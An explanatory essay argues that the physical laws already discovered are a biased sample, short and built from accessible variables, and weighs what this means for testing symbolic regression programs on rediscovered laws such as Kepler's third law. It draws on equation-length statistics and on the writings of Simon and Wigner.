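# Why the physical laws already discovered are an unrepresentative sample of those still undiscovered

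## What does it mean to call the known laws a biased sample?

A physical law is a general relation between measurable quantities that holds across many situations and supports prediction. Since the late 1970s, researchers have written computer programs that search data for such relations, and have tested them mostly on laws that physicists already knew. This practice assumes that a program that finds the old laws will be good at finding new ones. But the known laws are mostly short and low-dimensional (they depend on only a few variables), and their variables are accessible, meaning that people can perceive or measure them and already have concepts for them, as with length, mass or temperature. If people found these laws because they had those features, then undiscovered laws probably have them less often, and success with the old laws is weak evidence of success with new ones.

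The usual test case is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses it to test a program named SYRAN, which looks for expressions whose value stays the same from row to row of a table. The table lists the orbital period T and the semi-major axis a of 13 planets and dwarf planets. The semi-major axis is half the long axis of the orbit, and in effect the average distance from the Sun. Some of the expressions SYRAN returns are rearrangements of T²/a³ = constant, which is Kepler's law.

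The search can be simple. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* reprints the numbers that the psychologist Patrick Langley and his colleagues gave to BACON.1, an ancestor of today's programs. They describe three invented planets with distances D of 1, 4 and 9 and periods P of 1, 8 and 27. Because D and P rise together, BACON.1 divides one by the other, and D/P falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.33. Because D/P falls as D rises, it multiplies them, and D²/P is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those too. The result, D³/P², is 1 for every planet, and the search ends because the value is constant. Langley's team admitted that they had contrived the numbers to fit. A later version, BACON.3, worked with real distances for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* also lists versions of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's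 laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration among the program's results.

### What the programs do, and what people do for them

This kind of search is now called symbolic regression. A computer program looks for a formula that fits the data, searching for the form of the formula as well as its constants. Ordinary regression fixes the form beforehand (a straight line, say) and computes only the constants. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes a widely used program that starts from a population of short random formulas. It draws a small group, usually picks the formula that fits best, changes part of it at random and puts the altered copy back into the population, tuning the constants from time to time. At the end it reports the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, measured by the number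 of variables, constants and operations in the formula. Written as T·T/(a·a·a), Kepler's constant has length nine, because variables appear five times and there are four operations.

A rediscovery test gives a law-discovery algorithm data from a system whose law is known and checks whether the algorithm recovers it. The reasoning, which *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly, is that an algorithm that reliably rediscovers known laws is a credible tool for discovering new ones. Testing this way is reasonable because accurate prediction is weak evidence that an algorithm has found the right formula. With a little noise in the data, x² and x² + log x are nearly indistinguishable at large x, yet the missing logarithm may be the scientifically interesting part. Comparing the formula with the true one avoids this problem, but requires already knowing the law.

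The program's success on Kepler's law shows that it can find a relation of about that length in a table with those columns, which is limited evidence that it could find a law nobody knows. People can do this too. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) reports an experiment in which fourteen people received the planetary distances and periods as unlabelled numbers, with no hint of where they came from. Four of them found the law and a fifth came very close. Kepler, by his own account, worked for seventeen years on the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe before he arrived at the relation in 1618, and the arithmetic can hardly have been what delayed him. Heeffer thinks that Kepler was not searching through columns at all, but testing proportions from geometry and music against the observations.

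Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call solving a well-posed problem the "easy problem" of science and posing it the hard one. Their example is AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program that recovers Newton's law of gravitation from a table with nine input columns: two masses, six coordinates and the gravitational constant. Newton had to think of such a constant and work out that nothing else mattered, but the table supplies both ideas. Similarly, BACON.4 received the sines of the angles when it recovered the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it passes from air into water. Heeffer points out that the historical record would have misled it. Ptolemy's refraction angles from the second century (8 degrees, then 15.5, 22.5, 29 and so on) fit a quadratic formula perfectly, probably because someone had smoothed them so that each step was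 half a degree smaller than the last. A program given only those numbers would have returned the quadratic.

Extra columns in a dataset also make a law harder to find, but not impossible. In *Flexible Bayesian Nonlinear Model Configuration* (2020), the variables in Kepler's law are among ten candidates, and a standard symbolic regression package produced no meaningful formula when it had to consider all ten. The paper's own method recovered the law, and it did so more reliably with more computation.

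A formula can also fit the data without being a law. Heeffer notes that BACON's three invented planets satisfy a quadratic just as exactly as they satisfy Kepler's law: P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5. For Mercury's real distance, 0.387 of the Earth's, the quadratic gives a year of about minus nine days, while Kepler's law gives 88 days. Testing a formula on new cases often exposes a coincidental fit, though it can take a while. The Titius–Bode rule for planetary distances, 0.4 + 0.3k with k running 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, held up well as far as Uranus but put Neptune at 38.8 times the Earth's distance, when the true figure is about 30. *Kozax* (2025), which presents another symbolic regression program, lists this rule as "Bode's law" beside Kepler's and Newton's under the heading of law discovery, and one of the programs it compares recovered the correct equation for all three. A rediscovery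 test cannot distinguish the two real laws from the coincidence, a distinction physicists had already made.

### Sample, population and the argument

In statistics, a population is the whole collection that someone wants to know about, and a sample is the part they have examined. A selection effect is a difference between the two caused by how the sample was collected. For example, nearly all the stars visible to the naked eye are more luminous than the Sun, while most stars in the galaxy are dimmer than it. This difference arises without any observational error, because luminous stars can be seen from farther away. The stars missing from a naked-eye catalogue are therefore dimmer, on the whole, than the ones in it.

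The population is every physical law that holds in nature, and the sample is the laws people have stated. An undiscovered law is one that holds but that nobody has stated yet. Physicists are used to watching for selection effects in measurements, and *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of Sabine Hossenfelder's book on beauty in physics, grants that the danger within physics is usually small. Here, though, the things sampled are the laws themselves, and nobody has a complete list of them. In a related dispute, the philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers has argued that mathematics looks unreasonably effective in physics only because people remember the successes, and that most pages of pure mathematics have no application at all. *Mathematics Is Physics* (2015) replies that mathematics is not the same as its literature with every page counted equally, since some theories matter more than others. Similarly,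 whether the known laws are typical depends partly on what counts as one law and how much weight each should get.

The case for a selection effect runs as follows:

1. People found first the laws that were easy for people to find.
2. So the laws that remain are, on the whole, harder for people.
3. What is hard for people is hard for machines.
4. So a machine's success on known laws overstates the success it would have on undiscovered ones.

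The first two steps are about people, and one could settle them from the history of science, without running any programs. Someone might reject them on the grounds that laws are simple anyway. *Laws of Physics* (2023), for instance, takes as a basic principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws, other things being equal. Even if steps 1 and 2 are true, step 3 could still be false.

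Let discoverability, d, be the probability that people would have found a given law by now, and let the machine success rate, s, be the probability that a given method recovers that law from suitable data. Textbooks contain mostly laws with high d. Testing a method on them overestimates its success on undiscovered laws only if laws with high d also tend to have high s. If d and s are unrelated, the textbook laws are a fair sample for this purpose, even if they are unusual in other ways. If machines do best where people do worst, the test underestimates what the method can do.

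There is some evidence on each side. Kahlmeyer and colleagues note that the number of possible formulas grows at least exponentially with the number of operations, and that every known symbolic regression method has more trouble recovering more complex formulas. If length also held people back, then formulas that were harder for people to find tend to be harder for machines too. But King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes machines and human scientists as complementary, with machines better at tireless search over very large sets of hypotheses and people more flexible and better at choosing important questions. If he is right, step 3 cannot hold for every kind of law.

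### Four kinds of undiscovered law

"Undiscovered law" covers several quite different things, and the argument does not treat them alike.

Some undiscovered laws are fundamental and apply at energies or distances that no instrument has probed. People stated the fundamental laws they had evidence for, which excluded these. Step 3 holds here as well, because a program that fits formulas to data has no data to fit, even if it scores perfectly on textbook laws. A machine might still make progress by pure reasoning, as Einstein did when he imagined how one light beam would look from another, but a test that supplies a table of measurements does not measure that ability.

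Others are short relations that nobody has looked for, in data that people already have or could collect. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* describes one. The biophysicist Xavier Trepat's group had recorded the shapes of cells, the forces on them and a dozen other characteristics, and wanted to know what makes a cell divide. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo gave the data to their symbolic regression program, and within minutes it returned an equation in which division depends on the cell's size multiplied by how hard its neighbours squeeze it. The equation predicted division ten times more accurately than size alone. It is about as short as a law can be, but people had not found it because there were so many combinations to try. So the remaining law was hard for people and easy for a machine, and step 3 fails.

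Another kind is the effective law, which holds at one scale or in one regime and leaves out the finer detail beneath it. Kepler's third law is a mild case, since it omits the planet's own mass. *AI Descartes* (2021) gives the full version, in which the period depends on the sum of the star's and planet's masses. The effective laws still missing are largely those of systems with many interacting variables. For example, the climate physicist Laure Zanna wanted an equation for the combined effect of small ocean eddies on large currents, because a supercomputer cannot simulate both at once. She used sparse regression, which starts from a library of perhaps a thousand candidate terms and repeatedly deletes the least useful. It produced a short equation in terms of how the water rotates, stretches and shears. This required the right quantities, which are hard for both people and machines to choose,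 so it is unclear how far step 3 applies to effective laws. These kinds of law also overlap, since one could call the cell-division formula an effective law of living tissue.

Finally, some regularities have no short formula. Quanta Magazine notes that nobody expects an equation to separate pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Proteins are a more important scientific case. The sequence of a protein's building blocks largely fixes its folded shape, and King notes that the neural network AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins without the kind of explicit theory scientists traditionally prefer. A symbolic regression program will fail on such a regularity however well it does on Kepler's laws, while a neural network may succeed where people never could. Step 3 is therefore true of only one of these two kinds of machine. It is debatable whether these regularities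 belong in the population. They satisfy the definition because they relate measurable things and support prediction, but many physicists would hesitate to call them laws.

Nobody knows in what proportions the four kinds occur, and most of the evidence about machines falls outside all four. In *From Observation to Insight*, a review of equation discovery, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) judge that its successes are "primarily clustered around rediscovering isolated physical systems with known governing equations". They give no count and are arguing for their own alternative design, and the cell-division and ocean results are exceptions to the pattern. Some of this clustering would occur even if the methods worked equally well elsewhere, because researchers can mark a recovered formula right or wrong only where someone already knows the answer.

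One obstacle they name is harder to attribute to how people run tests. Searching for an equation requires variables at the right level of abstraction, and they call finding those variables "an open challenge". Trepat's group had chosen and measured the characteristics of their cells before any program processed the data. The roboticist Hod Lipson and his collaborators have tried to skip that step by training a neural network on video, then reducing the number of variables it could use until its predictions began to fail. This gave them the number of variables needed for a pendulum and for a flickering campfire, though Lipson told Quanta Magazine that the campfire's variables have no names.

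## What do the known laws look like when their equations are counted?

A few famous short laws, such as Kepler's third, cannot establish that the known laws are generally short. In *Statistical patterns in the equations of physics*, Constantin, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) counted the symbols in 1,101 formulas from four collections.

One collection is the AI Feynman dataset, a standard test set for symbolic regression made up of 100 equations from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, an undergraduate textbook. Another consists of 78 physics formulas from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. The largest has 852 formulas from *The Cambridge Handbook of Physics Formulas*, which covers nearly all of physics. The remaining 71 formulas come from *Encyclopaedia Inflationaris*, a review of theories of inflation, the burst of rapid expansion that many cosmologists think took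 place in the very early universe. All 71 are proposed formulas for the potential energy density of the inflaton, a hypothetical field that would have driven the expansion, so most of them must be wrong.

### Formulas as trees

Constantin and colleagues count the symbols in a formula by writing it as an expression tree. In Newton's law of gravitation, F = GmM/r², the division comes last, so it goes at the top of the tree. One branch below it leads to the numerator, where a multiplication joins G to another multiplication, which joins m to M. The other branch leads to a squaring, with r beneath it. The tree therefore has eight symbols, made up of a division, two multiplications, a squaring, and the four quantities G, m, M and r. They do not count the left-hand side, F. By the same method, Einstein's E = mc² has four symbols, and the formula for the entropy of a black hole, S = k_B·A·c³/4Għ,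 has twelve.

Binary operations, such as multiplication, join two things, and unary operations, such as squaring or taking a sine, act on one. In a formula's tree, the quantities at the ends of the branches outnumber the binary operations by one. A formula with i binary and j unary operations therefore has length 2i + j + 1. Newton's law of gravitation has three binary operations and one unary operation, so its length is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8.

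An equation's length depends on notation. Constantin and colleagues count squaring, cubing or raising to the fourth power as one symbol, because small powers are common in physics. Kepler's T²/a³ therefore has length five, instead of nine when written out as multiplications and divisions. The mean length for each collection is its number of symbols divided by its number of equations.

| Collection | Equations | Symbols | Shortest to longest | Mean length |
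|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman lectures | 100 | 1,173 | 3 to 30 | about 12 |
| Wikipedia named equations | 78 | 839 | 3 to 62 | about 11 |
| Cambridge handbook | 852 | 9,449 | 2 to 62 | about 11 |
| Inflation potentials | 71 | 1,371 | 7 to 77 | about 19 |

The average established formula is about as long as the one for black hole entropy, but such averages depend on which equations are counted. An earlier version of the study, *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics* (Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024), used only 41 equations from the Wikipedia list, and those averaged about 13 symbols.

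### Which symbols dominate

In the next count, all variables are one kind of symbol, whatever their letter, plain numbers are another, and constants such as G and π are a third. In the handbook, variables make up 27% of all symbols, multiplication 22%, plain numbers 13%, division 10% and constants 7.6%. These five kinds account for about four-fifths of the symbols in each of the three collections of established formulas. Addition and subtraction each make up 3% of the handbook's symbols, sine 0.8% and the logarithm 0.34%. That is about one sine for every eleven formulas and one logarithm for every 27. The 78 Wikipedia formulas contain two sines.

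A symbol's frequency falls roughly as exp(−r/3), where r is its rank and the most common symbol has r = 1. The frequency therefore halves about every two ranks. Scaled so that the frequencies add up to one, this curve gives 28%, 20%, 15% and 10% for the four most common symbols, compared with 27%, 22%, 13% and 10% in the handbook. At rank ten, both figures are 1.4%.

Ranking anything by frequency produces a falling curve, so only the curve's shape is informative. Words in ordinary language follow Zipf's law, in which frequency falls roughly as 1/r, where r is the rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first and the third about a third as often. Constantin and colleagues simulated 10,000 collections under each candidate curve to compare the curves on the real data. The exponential beat Zipf's law by a factor of more than ten billion in every collection. A more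 flexible version of Zipf's law, which adds a constant to the rank, looked like almost as good a fit as the exponential. The exponential beat it by an enormous factor in the Feynman and handbook collections, but only by a factor of several hundred in the other two.

The curve fits worst among the rarest symbols. Beyond rank 29 it predicts fewer than one occurrence among the handbook's 9,449 symbols, yet eleven kinds of symbol appear there, once each. They include the Bessel and Airy functions, which turn up in problems about waves. Constantin and colleagues acknowledge that a curve with a heavier tail might fit better. This matters for undiscovered laws because any unusual functions they need would fall in that tail.

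Some regularity comes from the grammar of formulas, whatever they describe. To measure it, the researchers generated 100 collections of random formulas with the same number and lengths as the Feynman set. For each formula, they drew a random tree and filled each position with a symbol of the right type, chosen with equal probability. In long random formulas, about a third of the symbols are quantities, a third unary operations and a third binary operations. The Feynman set has three kinds of quantity, five binary operations and eleven unary ones, so each quantity should make up about 11% of symbols, each binary operation about 7% and each unary operation about 3%. In the real set, multiplication makes up 22%, addition 2.6%, and all the unary operations together under 13%. Real equations clearly differ from random formulas, but this is a weak test because the random formulas ignore units and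 describe nothing.

### Nature's share and people's share

The study covers only formulas that give a quantity as a closed expression and omits every law that contains a derivative or an integral. That excludes much of fundamental physics, including Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics and the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. The formulas that remain are often solutions of such equations in cases simple enough to solve. A pendulum, for example, obeys a differential equation. For small swings the solution gives a period of 2π√(L/g), which has eight symbols, but for large swings the exact period is an integral with no elementary formula, so only the small-swing formula can enter the collection.

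This restriction suits the study's purpose of helping symbolic regression, but it adds a selection for solvable cases to whatever selection took place when people found the laws. Its effect on equation length is hard to judge, since Maxwell's equations are compact and their solutions often are not. The restriction is also incomplete. The Debye function, which physicists use for the heat capacity of solids, is an integral, but it counts as one symbol in the handbook because it has a name.

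A formula's length depends partly on which expressions have short names. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh x, has two symbols, but thirteen when written out in exponentials. Constantin and colleagues observe that physicists give compact names to expressions they use often. A law built from familiar pieces therefore looks simpler than an equally complicated law built from unfamiliar ones.

Units explain another part of the pattern. Both sides of an equation must have the same units, and multiplication and division are the operations that combine units. A sine, logarithm or exponential can act only on a pure number, so physicists must first construct one, such as the ratio of two lengths. Constantin and colleagues think this is why such functions are rare. If so, the functions should be rare in undiscovered laws too, because those laws must also have consistent units, and their rarity in textbooks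 is poor evidence of a selection effect. The researchers also think that physicists prefer forms they already know. That preference gives no reason to expect the same pattern in undiscovered laws.

Symbol frequencies fall more slowly in the inflation potentials, roughly as exp(−r/4), and Constantin and colleagues suggest several reasons. All 71 formulas describe the same quantity, usually as a function of a single variable, so variables make up a smaller share of the symbols. Cosmologists write the formulas in natural units, which set constants such as the speed of light to one. This removes many multiplications and divisions and makes it easier to form the pure numbers that sines and exponentials need. Almost every formula begins with an energy scale to the fourth power, so that operation is unusually common. Many of the formulas are also speculative, which left their inventors freer to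 combine operations. Inflation would also have happened at much higher energies than the other collections describe, and the rate of decline might vary with energy.

These reasons explain the slower decline better than the greater length. Natural units should shorten formulas by removing constants, yet the inflation potentials are well over 50% longer than the established formulas. Selection is one possible explanation, because the established formulas have survived decades of testing and use and the inflation potentials have not. The 71 potentials are competing guesses about one quantity, so they represent undiscovered laws poorly, but they do show that physicists are willing to write longer formulas when there is little evidence to rule them out.

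Constantin and colleagues propose a test to separate nature's contribution from human habit. A program would evolve populations of formulas required only to describe data from physical phenomena accurately. If the resulting formulas had the same symbol statistics as established formulas, the pattern would not be merely a product of convention or efficient communication. They report that preliminary experiments support this, but give no numbers and do not say which phenomena or operations they used.

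A clear result could show that the pattern does not depend on the notation, but it would be weak evidence about phenomena nobody has studied. The data would come from phenomena that people have chosen to measure, using variables they already had. The result would also depend on the program's list of operations, which a person has to write.

### Known laws as a guide to the search

Constantin and colleagues recommend using the pattern to steer symbolic regression, for example by penalising candidate formulas that have too many rare functions or too few multiplications. Others had already built the frequencies of known formulas into their programs. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, explain the method that they and their colleagues introduced in 2020. (They are the researchers whose program returned the cell-division equation.) The program gives each candidate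 formula a score with two parts, and the lowest total wins. One part measures how badly the formula fits the data, with an allowance for the number of adjustable constants. The other is −log p(m), where p(m) is the prior, the probability the program assigns to formula m before it has any data:

p(m) = exp[−Σ(αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)]

Here nₒ is the number of times operation o appears in the formula, and the sum runs over all operations. The researchers choose α and β for each operation so that the prior matches both how often the operation occurs in a collection of formulas from Wikipedia and how much that number varies between formulas. Operations that are rare in the collection lower a formula's probability more than common ones do.

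The expressions sin x and x² have the same length, but squares are about 15 times as common as sines in the 78 Wikipedia formulas. A program that used these frequencies as prior probabilities would need data favouring sin x by a factor of 15 before the two became equally probable. If each measurement favoured sin x by 10%, that would take about 28 measurements.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo concede that their prior is in a sense arbitrary, but argue that it is at least explicit. They also point out that omitting a prior amounts to expecting a long formula, because it treats all formulas as equally likely and long ones vastly outnumber short ones. To illustrate this, they generated data from a constant, 31, plus noise, and ran Cranmer's program on it with default settings. Their own program returned a constant in every trial, but Cranmer's always returned something more complicated, partly because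 of the rule it uses to choose among its best formulas.

A program can favour short formulas without copying textbook ones. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, describe a penalty of k log n for a formula with k symbols of n different kinds, which is the same for sin x as for x². They consider such a penalty a good choice for someone with no prior preference about operations, and then develop a prior that follows known equations more closely than Guimerà's does. They argue that counting operations ignores their arrangement. For example, sin(sin(x + y)) and sin x + sin y contain the same symbols, but a physicist would consider the sum of sines far more likely. They therefore train a small language model on well-known scientific equations, so that each symbol's probability depends on the symbols above it in the formula's tree.

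Bartlett and colleagues found that their methods, applied to data about the expansion of the universe, could lead to "more physically realistic equations" than their earlier approach. Since the prior rewards resemblance to known equations, this is weak evidence that the new equations are closer to the truth. *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026) applies the same kind of prior to dark matter halos, the clouds of invisible matter around galaxies and clusters. Its model was trained on the Feynman set and 41 Wikipedia equations, with the stated aim of favouring formulas that resemble functions already useful in physics. Nobody has settled the correct formula for a halo, so the known laws are influencing the search for an undiscovered one.

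Other methods copy other features. *Parsing the Language of Expression* (2025) considers the depth and width of the trees as well as combinations of operations. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its frequencies from the inflation potentials, which are speculative formulas about the early universe, and runs the resulting program on textbook laws, the Feynman equations, among other data.

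The Feynman set now serves as both test and training material. A program whose prior comes from those 100 equations has an advantage in any rediscovery test that uses them, but not on a law with an unfamiliar form. Such a prior also ties the machine success rate s to discoverability d, because the program gives a higher probability to the forms of the laws people have found, and so tends to do best where people did best. This makes step 3 of the selection argument, that what is hard for people is hard for machines, partly true by design.

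The prior matters less as data accumulate, because it stays fixed while the evidence grows with every measurement. With enough data its influence disappears, but with few or noisy measurements it can decide the result. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe a noise level above which no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. Near that level, many quite different formulas score almost equally well, which they say seems to be the normal situation with real datasets. More data cannot help if the prior gives the true formula a probability of zero, as it does when a law needs an operation missing from the program's list.

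## Why would the simple laws be found first?

Most formulas in physics textbooks are short, but that could be because most laws are short. For this to be a selection effect, there must be some reason why people would find a short law with few variables and familiar quantities sooner than a long one. Some possible reasons would apply to any investigator, human or not, while others come from human senses, patience and taste.

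### Searching

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, give the number of different formulas that someone can write with k binary operations, and so k + 1 quantities:

Cₖ × pᵏ × Lᵏ⁺¹

Here p is the number of available operations, L is the number of available quantities, and Cₖ, a Catalan number, is the number of shapes that a tree with k operations can have. There are two shapes for k = 2, because the inner operation can be on the left, as in (a + b) × c, or on the right, as in a × (b + c). The table below is for five available quantities and five available operations. Its last two columns give the time that a person working without rest and a computer would each need to try every formula.

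| Operations | Formulas | Person, one a minute | Computer, a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 2 hours | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 2 | 6,250 | 4 days | 6 milliseconds |
| 3 | 390,625 | 9 months | 0.4 seconds |
| 5 | about 2.05 billion | 3,900 years | 34 minutes |
| 8 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 billion years | 35 years |

Each extra operation multiplies the number of possible formulas by a factor that starts at 50 and rises towards 100. Anyone who tries short formulas before long ones will therefore finish the short ones quickly but get through only a tiny fraction of the long ones.

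These counts are too high, because Lample and Charton treat 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 as different expressions. The sum of five different quantities can be written in 1,680 ways (14 tree shapes times 120 orders). The program in *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) discards any formula equivalent to one it has already generated. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) replaces trees with graphs, so that a search of a given size covers more functions, and notes that searching all the small trees is often enough. These methods make the counts much smaller, but the counts still grow exponentially.

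Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars shows how much work it took to search for a law by hand. He began with a circle, but his best circular model missed some of Tycho's positions by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width. He then tried an egg-shaped oval before settling on the ellipse, and he had to compute the planet's positions himself for each candidate. Richard Hamming (1980), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, puts the work behind Kepler's three laws at twenty years of tedious computation. An ellipse needs only one more number than a circle to fix its shape. Kepler probably could not have found a curve that needed five or six more.

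People rarely search blindly, though. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) compares solving a problem to opening a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone who tries combinations at random will need fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, each dial takes about fifty attempts, so opening the safe takes about five hundred. BACON's rule of dividing one column by another when both rise together helped in a similar way, because the trend in the data indicated what to try next.

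Some laws provide more of these clicks than others. Someone can work out how the force in Newton's law of gravitation depends on distance without knowing how it depends on either mass. If a formula fits badly until every part is in place, there are no clicks, and the searcher faces something like the full count in the table.

### Measuring

Experiments have a similar problem. Suppose a result depends on m variables and a researcher wants to try ten values of each. Trying every combination takes 10ᵐ measurements, which is a thousand for three variables and a million for six. At a hundred measurements a day, a million would take about 27 years. But if the researcher can vary each of the six variables in turn while holding the other five fixed, and if each variable's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others, sixty measurements are enough.

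Physicists found the gas law one variable at a time, over about 170 years. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that the pressure of a fixed amount of air doubles when its volume halves at constant temperature. Jacques Charles and Joseph Gay-Lussac later held the pressure fixed and found that gases expand steadily as they warm. Émile Clapeyron combined these results in 1834. Each step needed only a short series of readings because every variable in P = nRT/V multiplies or divides the rest. Pressure therefore varies with volume in the same way at every temperature. If each variable had changed the effect of all the others in its own way, physicists would have had to measure every combination of values.

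Jiang and Xue (2023), in *Symbolic Regression via Control Variable Genetic Programming*, built this procedure into a symbolic regression program. In their example the true formula is y = x₁x₃ − x₂x₄. The program first holds x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 and varies only x₁. The results fit y = C₁x₁ − C₂, with C₁ = 0.1 and C₂ = 0.35. When the three variables are fixed at other values, the same form fits with C₁ = 0.8 and C₂ = 0.06. Constants that change between trials probably depend on the variables held fixed, so the program keeps the form of the equation, lets x₂ vary as well, and finds an expression to replace C₂. It repeats this until all four variables are in the formula. Jiang and Xue show that, for a certain class of formulas, this reduces an exponentially large search to a polynomial one.

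The procedure works only on a system that someone can control. Jiang and Xue concede that fully controlled experiments can be expensive or difficult, and in astronomy and climate science they are often impossible. Laws that can be observed in laboratory experiments were therefore easier to discover early. Kepler's third law is an exception that could be found without such experiments, because a planet's period depends almost entirely on one variable, its distance from the Sun.

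Even in a laboratory, an experimenter has to choose a phenomenon that depends on few conditions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, the physicist Eugene Wigner (1960) discusses Galileo's observation that two rocks dropped together from the same height land together. The result is the same in other places and at other times. It also doesn't depend on whether it is raining, whether the experiment takes place indoors or from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, or who drops the rocks. Wigner calls both kinds of irrelevance invariance. The irrelevance of place and time is a general principle, but experimenters have to find out case by case which other conditions matter.

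Wigner thinks Galileo's most important step in studying falling bodies was to restrict himself to fairly heavy ones. If he had dropped leaves, the result would have depended on their shape, their tilt and any draughts, and he might have found no law at all. Wigner concludes that physics would be impossible without phenomena that are independent of "all but a manageably small set of conditions".

This shows what physics needs to get started, but gives no reason to think that most phenomena are like that. Wigner says that the laws of nature make up only a small part of what people know about the inanimate world. These laws allow prediction only in exceptional circumstances, when all the relevant conditions are known. He considers machines such as radars the physicist's most spectacular achievement because the physicist creates those circumstances in them.

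### Quantities people could measure

A short law can stay undiscovered if nobody can measure the quantities it relates. Ohm's law, V = IR, has a single operation, so it belongs to the shortest class in the table, which has only 125 members. But nobody had a steady electric current to study until Alessandro Volta made the first battery in 1800, or a good way to measure one until Hans Christian Ørsted noticed in 1820 that a current turns a compass needle. Georg Ohm published his law in 1827.

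Time was also hard to measure. Wigner notes that the early Italian experiments on falling bodies could not be very accurate, partly because of air resistance and partly because nobody could measure short intervals. Galileo slowed the motion by rolling balls down gentle slopes, and timed it by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel as each ball rolled. He found that the distances covered in successive equal times are in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

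Better instruments also extend the range over which people can measure familiar quantities, and this can show that a short law only approximates a longer one. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed that the intensity of the radiation a hot body gives off at frequency ν is proportional to ν³/exp(bν/T), where T is the temperature and b a constant. This formula fitted the measurements available at the time, which were mostly at short wavelengths. In 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured much longer infrared wavelengths and found far more radiation than Wien's formula gives. Max Planck replaced Wien's formula with ν³/(exp(bν/T) − 1), which is two symbols longer. When bν/T is 10, the two formulas differ by about one part in 20,000. When it is 0.1, Wien's gives less than a tenth of the right amount. The shorter formula came first because the early instruments covered mainly the region where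 the extra term hardly matters.

Hamming suspects that people are limited by their minds as well as their instruments. Dogs can smell odours that people cannot, and people cannot see some wavelengths of light, so he thinks it should be no surprise if there are also thoughts people cannot think. He observes that people reason well about things of roughly their own size but have great trouble with the very small and the very large. Quantum mechanics is some evidence against an absolute limit, since physicists wrote down its equations and use them accurately while still arguing about what they mean. The suggestion is hard to test because nobody could give an example of an unthinkable thought.

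A law can also go undiscovered because nobody yet measures the quantities it relates. This makes the known laws unusual in their variables, but it doesn't favour short laws as the effort of searching does. A law that relates unmeasured quantities could be as short as Ohm's.

### Systems that come apart

Simon's essay is mainly about hierarchic systems, which consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own. He argues that many of them are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem but only weakly across subsystems. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms may still differ. After a few days the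 whole building will be at nearly one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it affects other rooms only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the long-run changes.

This makes the building easier to describe. Suppose it has ten rooms with ten cubicles each. If any cubicle could affect any other, a full description would need 4,950 numbers, one for each pair of cubicles. In Simon's building, a tenth as many are enough, 450 for pairs of cubicles in the same room and 45 for pairs of rooms.

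Simon finds the same structure in physics. Electrical forces are far stronger than gravity, but gravity matters far more in astronomy because positive and negative charges balance inside atoms, leaving almost no net charge over large regions. Newton could therefore treat a planet as a single mass without knowing anything about atoms. Each planet also moves almost as if the others were not there, because even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If the planets had been as heavy as the Sun, their orbits would have shifted constantly, and Kepler would have found no fixed value of T²/a³.

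Simon says that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but are not rare in nature. He considers whether this is a selection effect. Complex systems without a hierarchy, he writes, "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory and computation than people have. He leaves open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it only looks hierarchic because they miss the parts that are not.

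Simon does think the hierarchy is at least partly real, and he argues for this with a story about two watchmakers. Each makes watches of a thousand parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he puts them down, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then joins those. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. In the same way, complex things should form much faster out of stable pieces, so most existing complex things should be made of them. This is a good argument about molecules and organisms, which build up from parts. It is less convincing for a turbulent fluid, in which eddies of every size pass energy to slightly smaller ones and there is no natural place to divide the system.

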